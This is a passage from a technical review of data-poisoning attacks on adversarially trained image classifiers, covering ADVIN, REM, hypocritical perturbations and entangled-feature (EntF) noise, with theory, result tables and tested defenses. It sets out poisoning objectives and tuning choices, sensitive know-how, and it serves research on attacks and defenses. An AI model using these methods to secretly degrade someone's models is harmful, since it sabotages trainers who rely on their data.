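The claim is harder to accept because of what the noise contains. People also recognize objects by robust features such as outlines, so they are more likely to notice noise that adds robust features of a cat than non-robust noise of the same size. Tao and colleagues (2022) warn that giving an attacker a larger ball to work in risks changing an image's true label. This would violate the premise of an availability poison. If a picture of a dog really began to look like a cat, the label "dog" would no longer be correct, and the attack would be a form of mislabeling.

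ADVIN probably does not go that far on most images, but data owners who publish photographs want them to look good, not just be recognizable. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a central trade-off in the field, because stronger changes damage the model more but can leave visible artifacts that make the method impractical.

### Similar noise at a radius of 8/255

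Tao and colleagues (2022) object to ADVIN's radius and consider equal radii for poisoner and trainer more realistic. They tested a similar method under that condition. They adversarially trained a crafting model at 2/255, used it to compute untargeted error-maximizing noise of 8/255, and then adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on the poisoned data at 8/255. Unlike ADVIN, this method has no fixed targets or retraining step. The table gives averages over three runs, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack.

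| Dataset | Natural, clean data | Natural, poisoned data | Robust, clean data | Robust, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 93.95 | 87.50 | 50.50 | 42.48 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.15 | 52.14 | 24.30 | 22.71 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 49.34 | 49.52 | 18.54 | 16.83 |

The damage is moderate on SVHN and small elsewhere. When Tao and colleagues trained five other architectures on the same kind of noise on CIFAR-10, natural accuracy fell by 2 to 6 points and robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack fell by 2 to 3. ADVIN limited to 8/255 might do somewhat better, since retraining helped so much at the larger radius. But nothing in these results suggests that it would still destroy nearly all robustness at the smaller one.

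Work from the following year describes similar results for the poisons available until then. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, describe a consensus that poisons hardly harm adversarially trained models when the training radius is at least the poison radius. To challenge it, they designed a poison that lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 13.31 points with both radii at 8/255. They call this seven times better than existing methods, which implies that the earlier attacks lowered accuracy by about two points.

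### Two claims to be first

The ADVIN and REM papers each claimed to present the first poison that defeats adversarial training. Zhirui Wang and colleagues posted the ADVIN paper on November 19, 2021. Fu and colleagues published the REM paper at ICLR 2022 and called REM "the first and currently the only method" that prevents learning under adversarial training. Tao and colleagues list both among independent or concurrent work, so the two teams may not have known of each other's results.

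The two claims are partly about different measures. ADVIN's main result is a drop in robust accuracy, which Fu and colleagues did not measure, while REM lowers natural accuracy more. Both attacks lose most or all of their effect when the training radius matches the poison radius, so neither defeats adversarial training under the condition of the 2021 bound.

The experiments with EM noise weaken both claims further. Huang and colleagues had published EM noise earlier in 2021 without trying to overcome adversarial training, yet enlarging the noise was enough to cause much of the damage. ADVIN and REM contributed noise that is much more effective at the larger size.

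## Stability attacks on robust accuracy (2022)

Adversarially inducing noise destroys the robustness of an adversarially trained network, but it needs perturbations four times as large as the customary limit. In 2022, Tao and colleagues kept both the poison radius and the training radius at 8/255. Their poison lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 46.99% to 35.44% and raised natural accuracy by six percentage points. They call an attack that aims to lower robust accuracy a stability attack.

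Write $f_{\hat\theta}$ for the network that the trainer gets from adversarial training on the poisoned images. An ordinary availability poison tries to raise this network's loss on clean test images. A stability attack tries to raise its loss on clean test images that someone then attacks within a radius $\varepsilon$:

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_p}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\xi\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_{\hat\theta}(x+\xi),\,y\big)\Big].$$

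The 2021 bound does not rule out such an attack, because it limits only the loss on unchanged images.

Standard training gives almost no robustness even on clean data, so the attack matters only to trainers who use adversarial training to get a robust model. Tao and colleagues give the example of an organization that releases internal data for peer assessment but doesn't want competitors to build a robust model from it. The attack would also be useful to a saboteur, since the higher natural accuracy might encourage the trainer to deploy the model. It doesn't help someone who wants to stop a face recognition system from learning from their selfies.

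### Hypocritical perturbations

The poison consists of hypocritical perturbations, which make each image look more like its own class to a crafting model. The poisoner trains this model first, freezes its weights $\theta^*$, and solves

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_p} L\big(f_{\theta^*}(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Tao and colleagues had used the same objective for P2, one of the poisons they tested in 2021, and had crafted it with a model trained in the standard way. Unlike EM noise, these perturbations mostly strengthen features that already predict the label in clean images.

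The strengthened features are genuine, so they help the network classify clean test images, but many are non-robust. The added noise makes them strong enough in the training images to survive the trainer's perturbations, so adversarial training keeps them. Clean test images contain them only at their original strength, so an attacker can reverse them.

### The theory in the Gaussian example

Tao and colleagues prove this for their 2021 example, which has one robust feature of mean 1 and $d$ non-robust features of mean $\eta$ (for the class $y=+1$). The poisoner now shifts every feature by $\varepsilon$, including the robust one. As before, the best robust linear classifier shrinks each mean toward zero by the training radius and drops any feature whose mean reaches zero.

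The paper's first theorem covers error-maximizing noise, which changes the means to $1-\varepsilon$ and $\eta-\varepsilon$. If $\eta/2\le\varepsilon<1/2$, adversarial training at radius $\varepsilon$ drops all the non-robust features, as it did with the reversing poison, and returns the robust classifier, which uses only the first feature.

Hypocritical noise changes the means to $1+\varepsilon$ and $\eta+\varepsilon$. Shrinking them by $\varepsilon$ restores 1 and $\eta$, the true means in clean data. As a result, the second theorem states, adversarial training returns the same classifier that standard training would find on clean data. The trainer therefore gains no robustness from using adversarial training.

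The shrinkage rule also gives the result for larger training radii. If $\varepsilon_a\ge\varepsilon_p$, a feature with a clean mean of $\mu>0$ gets a weight proportional to

$$\max\big(\mu+\varepsilon_p-\varepsilon_a,\,0\big)=\max\big(\mu-(\varepsilon_a-\varepsilon_p),\,0\big).$$

Adversarial training at radius $\varepsilon_a$ on hypocritical data is thus equivalent to adversarial training at the smaller radius $\varepsilon_a-\varepsilon_p$ on clean data. To drop the non-robust features, the trainer needs $\varepsilon_a-\varepsilon_p$ to be at least $\eta$, and so needs a training radius of $\varepsilon+\eta$. The third theorem states this requirement and adds that below that radius the classifier still relies on all the non-robust features.

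A numerical example shows how large the effect can be. If $\sigma=1/3$, $\eta=0.01$ and $d=3/\eta^2=30{,}000$, and both the poisoner and the test-time attacker can change each feature by up to $\varepsilon=0.02$, the formulas give these accuracies, in percent, on the clean distribution.

| Training data | Training radius | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.02 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
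| Error-maximizing noise | 0.02 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| Hypocritical noise | 0.02 | 100.0 | 0.1 |
| Hypocritical noise | 0.025 | 100.0 | 11.6 |
| Hypocritical noise | 0.028 | 100.0 | 85.6 |
| Hypocritical noise | 0.03 | 99.9 | 99.8 |

With a training radius of 0.02, hypocritical noise removes almost all robustness and slightly raises natural accuracy. On unchanged inputs, the non-robust features together carry three times as much evidence as the robust feature, but the attacker can reverse all of it. Robustness returns gradually as the radius grows from 0.02 to 0.03, because the classifier relies less and less on the non-robust features until it drops them.

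A trainer with only poisoned data would not notice the problem. On new examples from the poisoned distribution, the classifier in the third row has almost 100% robust accuracy, because the non-robust features in that distribution have means of 0.03 and an attack of 0.02 cannot reverse them.

### Twice the poison radius

The fourth theorem applies to any data distribution and any poison within the radius. It states that a classifier's adversarial risk on clean data at radius $\varepsilon$ is at most its adversarial risk on the poisoned data at radius $2\varepsilon$:

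$$R_{\text{adv}}^{\varepsilon}(f,D)\ \le\ R_{\text{adv}}^{2\varepsilon}(f,\hat D).$$

The proof uses the triangle inequality. An attacked test image lies within $\varepsilon$ of the clean image, which lies within $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned one. The attacked image is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$ from the poisoned image, inside the ball that the trainer searches. For example, with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the poisoner may raise a color value from 100 to 108, and an attacker may lower the clean value to 92. A trainer with a radius of 16/255 searches from 92 to 124, a range that just includes the attacked value.

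In the Gaussian example the trainer needs a radius of only $\varepsilon+\eta$, but no multiple of $\varepsilon$ smaller than $2\varepsilon$ works for every distribution. Suppose the non-robust features have a mean just below $\varepsilon$, so an attack can only just reverse them. Hypocritical noise raises this mean to almost $2\varepsilon$, and by the shrinkage rule the trainer needs a radius that large to drop them.

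Tao and colleagues say a radius of $2\varepsilon$ is enough to ensure robustness at $\varepsilon$. As with the 2021 bound, this is true only if the trainer can make the adversarial loss on the poisoned data small. For an arbitrary poison, applying the triangle inequality again guarantees only that the lowest adversarial risk on the poisoned data at $2\varepsilon$ is no higher than the lowest adversarial risk on clean data at $3\varepsilon$. For a poison of 8/255, the guaranteed robust accuracy is therefore the best that any classifier could reach on clean data at 24/255. Published robust accuracies for CIFAR-10 are already below 30% at 16/255. Hypocritical noise weakens the guarantee less than this suggests, because it makes the training classes easier to separate and so lowers the adversarial loss.

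### Results at equal radii

For the main experiment, Tao and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five poisons. The adversarial training and the poisons all used a radius of 8/255. The table gives percentages averaged over three runs.

| Poison | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20-step PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.17 | 50.63 | 46.99 |
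| L2C | 81.25 | 48.25 | 44.79 |
| EM | 83.67 | 50.74 | 47.25 |
| NTGA | 82.99 | 49.17 | 45.36 |
| Error-maximizing | 77.35 | 49.95 | 46.13 |
| Hypocritical | 88.07 | 37.61 | 35.44 |

The four older poisons change robust accuracy against AutoAttack by at most 2.2 points, and EM noise does not lower it. Hypocritical noise lowers it by 11.6 points, which chance cannot explain because the standard deviations between runs are below one point.

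By contrast, the error-maximizing noise of Fowl and colleagues barely affects robust accuracy but lowers natural accuracy by 4.8 points from a clean AT baseline trained with the same code. Comparing Fowl and colleagues' own result with baselines from other papers had suggested a smaller drop.

The poison is much weaker on CIFAR-10 than in the numerical example, where it removed nearly all robustness. If it cancelled the whole training radius, the network would match one given standard training on clean data, with 94% natural and 0% robust accuracy. The poisoned network's accuracies fall between these and the clean AT baseline's, so the poison apparently cancels only part of the radius.

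Hypocritical noise also lowered robust accuracy against AutoAttack on three other datasets, by 15.1 points on SVHN, 5.6 on CIFAR-100 and 6.0 on Tiny-ImageNet, while natural accuracy rose by two to seven points. These drops are roughly two to four times as large as those from error-maximizing noise computed with the same crafting model. The two kinds of noise differ only in whether they raise or lower the crafting model's loss, so the comparison supports the first two theorems fairly directly. However, error-maximizing noise still did some harm on these datasets, whereas it is harmless in the Gaussian example.

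The noise transfers well to other architectures. Tao and colleagues computed it on ResNet-18 and trained VGG-16, GoogLeNet, DenseNet-121, MobileNetV2 and a wide ResNet on the poisoned data. Robust accuracy against PGD fell by 12 to 14 points on all five, about as much as on ResNet-18. DenseNet-121 lost 12.3 points, although REM noise had hardly lowered its natural accuracy. Perhaps the features of real images that networks use to predict the label vary less between architectures than the artificial patterns they learn easily.

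### REM as a stability attack

REM noise resembles hypocritical noise because it lowers the loss of an adversarially trained crafting model. It was designed to lower natural accuracy, but it does not do so when the adversarial training radius equals its own, so it had seemed harmless in that setting. Tao and colleagues ran the original code and also measured robust accuracy. Adversarial training at 8/255 reached 85.63% natural accuracy on REM data but only 33.09% robust accuracy against AutoAttack. That robust accuracy is 14 points, or almost a third, lower than adversarial training achieves on clean data.

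For a fair comparison, Tao and colleagues added REM's random transformations to their own method, hypocritical noise, which brought robust accuracy down to 32.79%. This is only 0.3 points lower than REM's result, with standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.37, and REM lowered accuracy more under two of the other attacks they tried. They conclude that their method is reliably more effective than REM, but the results are better described as a tie. Poisoning CIFAR-10 took 36 minutes with hypocritical noise and more than 22 hours with REM.

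### Why the crafting model should be slightly robust

The harm done by hypocritical noise depends heavily on the model used to craft it. Tao and colleagues found that the noise was most harmful when they had adversarially trained this model at a radius of 2/255, a quarter of the poison radius. Ten epochs of training were enough.

The idea comes from the Gaussian example, where the crafting model is the best standard classifier. This classifier is not robust at 0.02, but with the numbers used above, it keeps 93% accuracy when an attacker may change each feature by 0.01. Deep networks from standard training are much less resistant. Noise crafted with them would probably strengthen fragile patterns, many of which adversarial training could still disrupt.

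A crafting model trained at the full 8/255 has a different drawback. It relies mainly on features that survive an attack of that size, and a model that learns these features is robust. The features most useful to the poisoner are strong enough to survive adversarial training when noise of 8/255 reinforces them, but weak enough in clean images for an attack of 8/255 to reverse them. A crafting model trained at 2/255 apparently relies on many such features.

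To check that the poisoned network had learned non-robust features, Tao and colleagues used a 2019 test by Ilyas and colleagues. They chose a random class for each training image, perturbed the image slightly until the poisoned network assigned it to that class, and labeled it with that class. The labels look wrong to a person, so the only useful information in the new dataset is the non-robust features the perturbations added. A new network trained on this dataset classified 56.77% of clean test images correctly. When the perturbations came from a network adversarially trained on clean data, accuracy was 27.46%. The poisoned network had evidently learned far more non-robust features that predict the true classes than the other network had.

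### Repairing the damage with a larger radius

As the theory predicts, a larger training radius restores robustness. Tao and colleagues tried radii from 8/255 to 16/255 with ordinary PGD training and two variants. TRADES penalizes changes in the network's output when the input is perturbed, and MART gives extra weight to examples the network gets wrong. The table shows the best radius for each method.

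| Training data | Method | Training radius | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | PGD | 8/255 | 82.17 | 46.99 |
| Hypocritical | PGD | 8/255 | 88.07 | 35.44 |
| Hypocritical | PGD | 14/255 | 80.00 | 48.63 |
| Hypocritical | TRADES | 12/255 | 79.63 | 47.83 |
| Hypocritical | MART | 14/255 | 77.29 | 47.67 |

PGD training with a radius of 14/255 raised robust accuracy slightly above its level with clean data and the usual radius. Data augmentation at 8/255 helped much less. Gaussian smoothing, the best augmentation, reached 40.07% robust accuracy, and Cutout, which masks a random patch of each image, reached 37.61%.

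The repair lowers natural accuracy from 88.07% to 80.00%, but most of that drop reverses the gain from the poison. The repaired model is 2.2 points below the clean AT baseline, a gap not much larger than the variation between runs. On clean data, a radius of 14/255 would normally reduce accuracy far more. Here, part of the radius probably goes toward offsetting the poison, as in the Gaussian example.

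The loss of accuracy is therefore small only if the data contains hypocritical noise. Tao and colleagues recommend a training radius of about 1.5 to 1.75 times the poison radius, but a trainer who followed this advice on clean data as a precaution could lose much more accuracy. They also acknowledge that finding a good radius takes a lot of computing, because each candidate requires another run of adversarial training, and that training at large radii may need more data.

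Tao and colleagues also chose the best radii on clean test images, which a trainer with only poisoned data would not have.

### When some of the data is clean

The theory and the main experiments assume that the poisoner can alter the whole training set. Tao and colleagues hope to relax this assumption in future work, but they ran one test with mixtures of clean and hypocritical images. It used adversarial training at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and measured robust accuracy with 20-step PGD.

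| Clean share | Robust, clean part alone | Robust, mixture | Natural, clean part alone | Natural, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 37.61 | – | 88.07 |
| 10% | 30.65 | 41.51 | 63.90 | 87.49 |
| 20% | 37.99 | 43.66 | 70.99 | 88.30 |
| 40% | 44.95 | 46.98 | 77.11 | 86.46 |
| 60% | 47.17 | 49.20 | 80.33 | 85.29 |
| 80% | 49.78 | 50.56 | 81.60 | 82.72 |
| 100% | 50.63 | – | 82.17 | – |

Adding clean data reduces the damage more gradually than it does with ordinary availability poisons under standard training, where 5% clean data was often enough to restore most of the accuracy. Here, 10% clean data recovers 3.9 of the 13 points lost, and 20% recovers 6. One likely reason is that the shortcuts created by ordinary poisons are absent from clean images, so a few clean images are enough to make the network learn other features. Hypocritical features also predict the label in clean images,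 though less reliably under attack.

A saboteur who controls 80% of the data could therefore still lower robust accuracy by 7 points. The result is less encouraging for a data owner, because the poisoned images still help the trainer when little of the data is clean. When 10% of the data was clean, they raised robust accuracy by almost 11 points and natural accuracy by almost 24.

### Later work on poisoning robustness

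Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, studied how these poisons affect the robust generalization gap, the difference between a network's adversarial loss on its training images and on new ones. They proved upper bounds on this gap that depend on the data distribution, and argued that a poison can shrink the gap by making the poisoned data easier to fit robustly. In their experiments, hypocritical, EM and REM noise all narrowed the gap when the new images carried the same kind of noise. Stronger hypocritical noise on CIFAR-100 narrowed the gap further but lowered robust test accuracy.

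Trainers usually take a small gap as a good sign, which makes the attack harder to notice. The experiments do not test equal training and poison radii. The training radius was 4/255, and the poison radius in the CIFAR-10 comparison was 8/255.

Others have tried to lower robustness without relying on adversarial training. *Deferred Poisoning* (2024) describes noise that leads a network to a steep point of the loss surface. The network is meant to perform normally during training and validation but be easier to fool later. On CIFAR-10, three measures of a ResNet-18's robustness fell by 44% to 69%, while its accuracy fell from 81% to 76%. The attack was easier to notice on VGG-16, whose accuracy fell from 89% to 75%.

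Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, try to reduce both kinds of accuracy. Their untargeted attack attaches tiny stickers to the training images to degrade an adversarially trained model's performance on all test data. The stickers are also meant as a visible warning against unauthorized collection.

Some later accounts of adversarial training still overlook attacks on robustness. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026) calls adversarial training a powerful remedy for most attacks. That is fair for NTGA, the poison it surveys, which lowered robust accuracy by less than two points in Tao and colleagues' test. But the survey also claims that an adversarially trained model cannot be fooled by adversarial inputs or training-time perturbations, and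 hypocritical noise is a counterexample.

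## Entangled-feature poisons at equal radius (2023)

Hypocritical noise raises natural accuracy, while REM and ADVIN lower it substantially only when the poison radius is larger than the training radius. Wen and colleagues designed entangled-feature noise (EntF), a poison that lowers natural accuracy without a larger radius. With both radii at 8/255, EntF reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 84.88% to 71.57%. Accuracy still dropped by ten points when the training radius was twice the poison radius. Wen's 2024 dissertation, *(Un)Trustworthy Data in Adversarial Machine Learning*, describes the method and experiments in detail.

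### Mixing the classes

Most availability poisons add a pattern that makes the labels easier to predict. EntF makes them harder to predict by giving images of different classes similar features. Wen took the idea partly from label-flipping attacks, in which both dog and cat pictures are labeled "dog". An availability poisoner can't change labels, so EntF mixes the features instead.

The poisoner first adversarially trains a crafting model on the clean data, with a crafting radius of 4/255. The next-to-last layer of such a network converts each image into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer computes the class from them. Write $h(x)$ for the features of image $x$ and $X_c$ for the clean images of class $c$. The average features of the class, called its centroid, are

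$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{|X_c|}\sum_{x\in X_c}h(x).$$

EntF-push moves each image as far as possible from the centroid of its own class:

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_p}\ \big\|h(x_i+\delta_i)-\mu_{y_i}\big\|_2.$$

EntF-pull moves each image toward the centroid of the nearest other class, $y'_i$:

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_p}\ \big\|h(x_i+\delta_i)-\mu_{y'_i}\big\|_2.$$

EntF-pull moves a dog image whose features are closest to those of cats toward the average features of cats. EntF-push moves it away from the average features of dogs, in whatever direction takes it furthest. The image keeps the label "dog" in both cases.

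Wen and colleagues solved both problems with 300 PGD steps per image and simulated the trainer's data augmentation, as Fowl and colleagues had done for error-maximizing noise. Wen and colleagues' released code reuses part of the earlier program. Their method therefore differs from error-maximizing noise mainly in its robust crafting model and its use of distances between features instead of the classification loss.

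As Wen made the crafting model more robust by raising the crafting radius from 0 to 8/255, the poison did more damage under adversarial training and less under standard training. The noise also changed from random-looking patterns to patterns that follow the content of the image. As with ADVIN, the noise apparently has to alter robust features to work under adversarial training. Any crafting radius from 2/255 to 8/255 worked well, which makes EntF easier to tune than hypocritical noise.

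### Results at equal radii

The table gives natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 after adversarial training, with both radii at 8/255.

| Poison | Natural accuracy | Difference from clean AT baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.88 | – |
| Hypocritical, standard crafting model | 84.96 | +0.08 |
| EM | 84.91 | +0.03 |
| Random pattern shared by each class | 84.06 | −0.82 |
| Error-maximizing (Fowl and colleagues) | 83.11 | −1.77 |
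| ADVIN | 86.76 | +1.88 |
| Hypocritical, robust crafting model | 86.56 | +1.68 |
| REM | 84.21 | −0.67 |
| EntF-pull | 72.99 | −11.89 |
| EntF-push | 71.57 | −13.31 |

The claim that EntF is seven times better than existing methods matches a comparison with Fowl and colleagues' error-maximizing noise, the most harmful older poison in the table.

Wen tested a simple variant of the error-maximizing noise, untargeted and computed with the same robust crafting model as EntF. It lowered accuracy to 72.86%, a drop of 12.02 points, which is much closer to EntF's result. So most of EntF's advantage over the older poisons on CIFAR-10 does not depend on centroids. Centroids make more difference on datasets with more classes, as the next table shows for CIFAR-100 and the 200-class Tiny-ImageNet.

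| Dataset | Clean data | Untargeted error-maximizing, robust crafting model | EntF-push |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.88 | 72.86 | 71.57 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.50 | 50.45 | 47.29 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 51.95 | 45.47 | 41.32 |

Tao and colleagues had tried similar untargeted noise in 2022, with a crafting radius of 2/255 instead of 4/255. It lowered natural accuracy by four points on CIFAR-100 and not at all on Tiny-ImageNet, while Wen measured drops of nine and six points. Wen's larger crafting radius probably accounts for some of the difference.

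The first comparison also leaves out SEP, which lowered accuracy by 8.4 points at the same radii in Liu and colleagues' 2026 tests. The two figures come from different code, but they suggest that EntF is less than twice as harmful as SEP. All the EntF results come from the team that designed it, and the tables have no error margins, so a test of both poisons in the same code would be useful.

ADVIN, by Zhirui Wang and colleagues, shows that a robust crafting model isn't enough to defeat adversarial training. At a radius of 8/255, its noise raised natural accuracy, probably because its fixed target classes keep the added features linked to the label. Untargeted noise can push two dog images toward different classes, which mixes the classes more. Wen suggests that the ADVIN and REM teams overlooked untargeted noise as a baseline because targeted noise had done more harm under standard training.

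Wen reversed the objective of EntF-push to test whether the mixing causes the damage, so the noise moved each image toward the centroid of its own class. Accuracy rose to 88.72%, almost four points above the clean AT baseline, much as it had with hypocritical noise.

EntF also substantially lowered accuracy under the TRADES and MART variants of adversarial training. With all three methods, accuracy on clean test images rose throughout training but ended lower than with clean training data. Stopping early therefore doesn't help, whereas networks trained on ordinary availability poisons often do best after a few epochs and then get worse.

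### Larger training radii

Wen also varied both radii. The table gives natural accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the difference from the clean AT baseline at the same training radius in parentheses.

| Poison radius | Training radius 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 90.31 | 84.88 | 73.78 |
| 4/255 | 84.37 (−5.94) | 79.25 (−5.63) | 69.35 (−4.43) |
| 8/255 | 75.39 (−14.92) | 71.57 (−13.31) | 63.73 (−10.05) |
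| 16/255 | 50.27 (−40.04) | 60.29 (−24.59) | 53.03 (−20.75) |

REM loses nearly all its effect on natural accuracy once the training radius reaches three quarters of the poison radius. EntF has no such threshold, and the drop it causes at 8/255 shrinks only from 15 points to 10 as the training radius grows from half to twice the poison radius. Over the same range, adversarial training on clean data loses 16.5 points, more than the 5 points recovered. The smallest of the three training radii gave the best accuracy against EntF.

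### Why the 2021 bound still holds

Li and colleagues describe EntF as a challenge to the consensus that a large enough training radius prevents most of the harm. EntF doesn't contradict the 2021 bound, even though every clean image lies within the trainer's ball, because the bound allows a high natural risk whenever the adversarial risk on the poisoned data is high.

According to Wen's dissertation, this result occurs because the defense assumes that adversarial training can make the adversarial risk on the poisoned data small, and EntF breaks this assumption. As evidence, Wen plots the adversarial risk over 100 epochs of training on clean and on poisoned data.

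A rough calculation confirms that the numbers are compatible with the bound. A network that misclassifies 28.43% of clean images has an average cross-entropy loss on them of at least $0.2843\times\ln 2\approx 0.20$. The bound then requires an average adversarial loss of at least 0.20 on the poisoned data. The losses in Wen's plot run from roughly 0.8 to 2.2, well above this minimum. (The plot is for training images and the error rate is for test images, but the margin is wide.)

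The bound leaves room for EntF to do damage, but it doesn't predict how much. Even on clean data, the loss apparently stays above 0.69, too high for the bound to guarantee anything about the error rate, yet the network classified 84.88% of test images correctly. An accuracy of 71.57% is also far above the roughly 30% that follows from robust accuracy at the combined radius of 16/255.

The Gaussian example gives a better idea of the size of the effect. Untargeted error-maximizing noise, which did almost as much damage as EntF on CIFAR-10, lowers a feature's mean from $\mu$ to $\mu-\varepsilon_p$. Adversarial training then shrinks the mean by another $\varepsilon_a$. If $\varepsilon_a\ge\varepsilon_p$, the feature's weight is proportional to

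$$\max\big(\mu-(\varepsilon_a+\varepsilon_p),\,0\big).$$

In this example, adversarial training on the poisoned data is equivalent to adversarial training on clean data at the larger radius $\varepsilon_a+\varepsilon_p$. (Hypocritical noise subtracts the poison radius instead.) The noise was harmless in the original example because the robust feature was strong enough for adversarial training to keep it at either radius. The noise does harm when useful features have means between $\varepsilon_a$ and $\varepsilon_a+\varepsilon_p$, because adversarial training keeps these features on clean data but drops them on the poisoned data.

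Wen's results come surprisingly close to this rule, although a deep network doesn't have to follow it and Wen does not make the comparison. With the poison and training radii both at 4/255, accuracy on EntF data was 84.37%, almost the same as the 84.88% on clean data at a training radius of 8/255. With both at 8/255, it was 71.57%, compared with 73.78% on clean data at 16/255. When the poison radius is larger than the training radius, the rule no longer applies, because the noise can also reverse some features, and EntF does more damage. Accuracy was 75.39% with a poison radius of 8/255 and a training radius of 4/255, and 79.25% with the two radii swapped.

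Some evidence also supports the opposite rule. Wen trained at a radius of 16/255 on data poisoned at 8/255 and measured 85.76% accuracy with REM and 82.26% with hypocritical noise from a robust crafting model. These figures are far above the 73.78% for clean data at a training radius of 16/255 and close to the 84.88% for clean data at 8/255, the difference between the training and poison radii. However, Liu and colleagues found that REM raised accuracy by less than three points in the same setting, so the close agreement may be partly chance.

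If the rule is roughly right, increasing the training radius to cover the poison can't undo EntF, because it also increases the combined radius. But when the poison and training radii are both 8/255, EntF would reduce accuracy only about as much as doubling the training radius would on clean data.

### How much a 13-point drop matters

EntF does little damage to adversarial training compared with what availability poisons do to standard training. In Wen's tests, the error-maximizing noise of Fowl and colleagues reduced a standard network's accuracy from 94.59% to 9.91%. An adversarially trained network still classifies more than 70% of images correctly after EntF, so the method offers weak protection to a data owner who wants to make pictures useless for training.

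Wen and colleagues point out that the drop in accuracy equals that from discarding 83% of the training data, so training on the 50,000 poisoned images works about as well as training on 8,500 clean ones. This comparison makes the poison look stronger than the accuracy figures do, partly because a network can learn a lot from a small part of CIFAR-10. Discarding 60% of the clean images would lower accuracy by less than six points.

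EntF is more impressive when some of the data is clean. The table gives natural accuracy at equal radii of 8/255.

| Poisoned share | Clean part alone | Clean part plus EntF images |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83.66 | 81.41 |
| 40% | 81.82 | 78.67 |
| 60% | 79.16 | 75.84 |
| 80% | 73.23 | 73.56 |

When up to 60% of the images are poisoned, the trainer would do better to discard the poisoned images than to use them. A saboteur who controls a fifth of the data can lower accuracy by 3.5 points, only 1.2 of which come from the loss of clean images. With REM, by contrast, poisoning 80% of the data lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points when the training radius was half the poison radius. EntF images probably continue to do harm because they carry robust features under the wrong labels, which contradict what the network learns from the clean images. Unlike a shortcut, these features are necessary for classification,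 so the network can't ignore them.

The poisoner can compute the centroids without the whole dataset. When Wen used only the clean versions of the images to be poisoned, accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. The poisoner still needs a suitable crafting model, and Wen lists crafting poisons without one as an open problem. Earlier attempts to make poisons without access to the data often fail against adversarial training.

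### Transfer to other networks

Wen computed EntF noise on ResNet-18 and adversarially trained four other networks on it.

| Network | Clean data | EntF | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 84.88 | 71.57 | −13.31 |
| ResNet-34 | 86.58 | 73.05 | −13.53 |
| VGG-19 | 75.99 | 64.66 | −11.33 |
| DenseNet-121 | 87.22 | 74.35 | −12.87 |
| MobileNetV2 | 80.11 | 67.21 | −12.90 |

The drop is similar for all five architectures, including DenseNet-121, which had largely resisted REM and SEM. Like hypocritical noise, EntF alters features of real images, which may be why it transfers well.

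### Defenses aimed at EntF

Adding data augmentation to adversarial training didn't help. Wen tried random noise, JPEG compression, conversion to grayscale, and three methods that mix or mask images. Random noise gave the best accuracy, 71.88%, and four of the six methods lowered accuracy. Some of these methods may also lower accuracy on clean data, so the worst results don't necessarily mean that the methods strengthen the poison.

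Wen then considered trainers who know some or all of how EntF works. A trainer who knows only that the classes overlap could remove images whose features lie close to those of another class. The best version of this filter raised accuracy to 72.43%. A trainer who knows the exact algorithm could try to reverse it by pulling each poisoned image back toward its class centroid, which raised accuracy to 75.32%.

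These trainers need a good robust model to find the original features, but they have only poisoned data to train it on. A trainer with a clean robust model for the task could use that model directly. Wen also tested the reversal with a model trained on CIFAR-100, which a trainer might have from another source, but accuracy rose only to 72.97%.

Another attempt changed adversarial training itself to search for the perturbation that moved the image furthest from its class centroid, rather than the one with the highest classification loss. This gave 86.84% accuracy on clean data but only 72.99% on EntF data. Wen suspects that the centroids are uninformative early in training, when the network hasn't yet learned much.

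None of these defenses did better than lowering the training radius to 4/255, which gave 75.39%. The smaller radius reduces robustness somewhat, so it suits only those who use adversarial training purely to remove the poison. Wen suggests that methods for learning from mislabeled data might lead to better defenses.

### A hybrid for standard and adversarial training

A trainer who doesn't need a robust model can lower the radius further, all the way to standard training. EntF noise from a robust crafting model is less harmful there, while noise from a standard crafting model can reduce a standard network to chance. To cover both cases, Wen computed noise on several crafting models together. Write $h_0$ for the features of a model from standard training, and $h_1$ and $h_2$ for those of models adversarially trained at 2/255 and 4/255, each with its own centroids. The hybrid noise solves

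$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_p}\ \big\|h_0(x_i+\delta_i)-\mu_{y_i,0}\big\|_2+\sum_{k=1}^{2}\lambda_k\big\|h_k(x_i+\delta_i)-\mu_{y_i,k}\big\|_2,$$

where the weights $\lambda_k$ set the importance of each robust model.

The table compares this poison with others at 8/255. The third column gives the trainer's best natural accuracy across standard training and adversarial training at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255.

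| Training data | Standard training | Best of four options | Best training radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.59 | 94.59 | None |
| Error-maximizing (Fowl and colleagues) | 9.91 | 88.98 | 4/255 |
| EM | 25.69 | 90.47 | 4/255 |
| REM | 25.59 | 85.76 | 16/255 |
| ADVIN | 77.31 | 90.08 | 4/255 |
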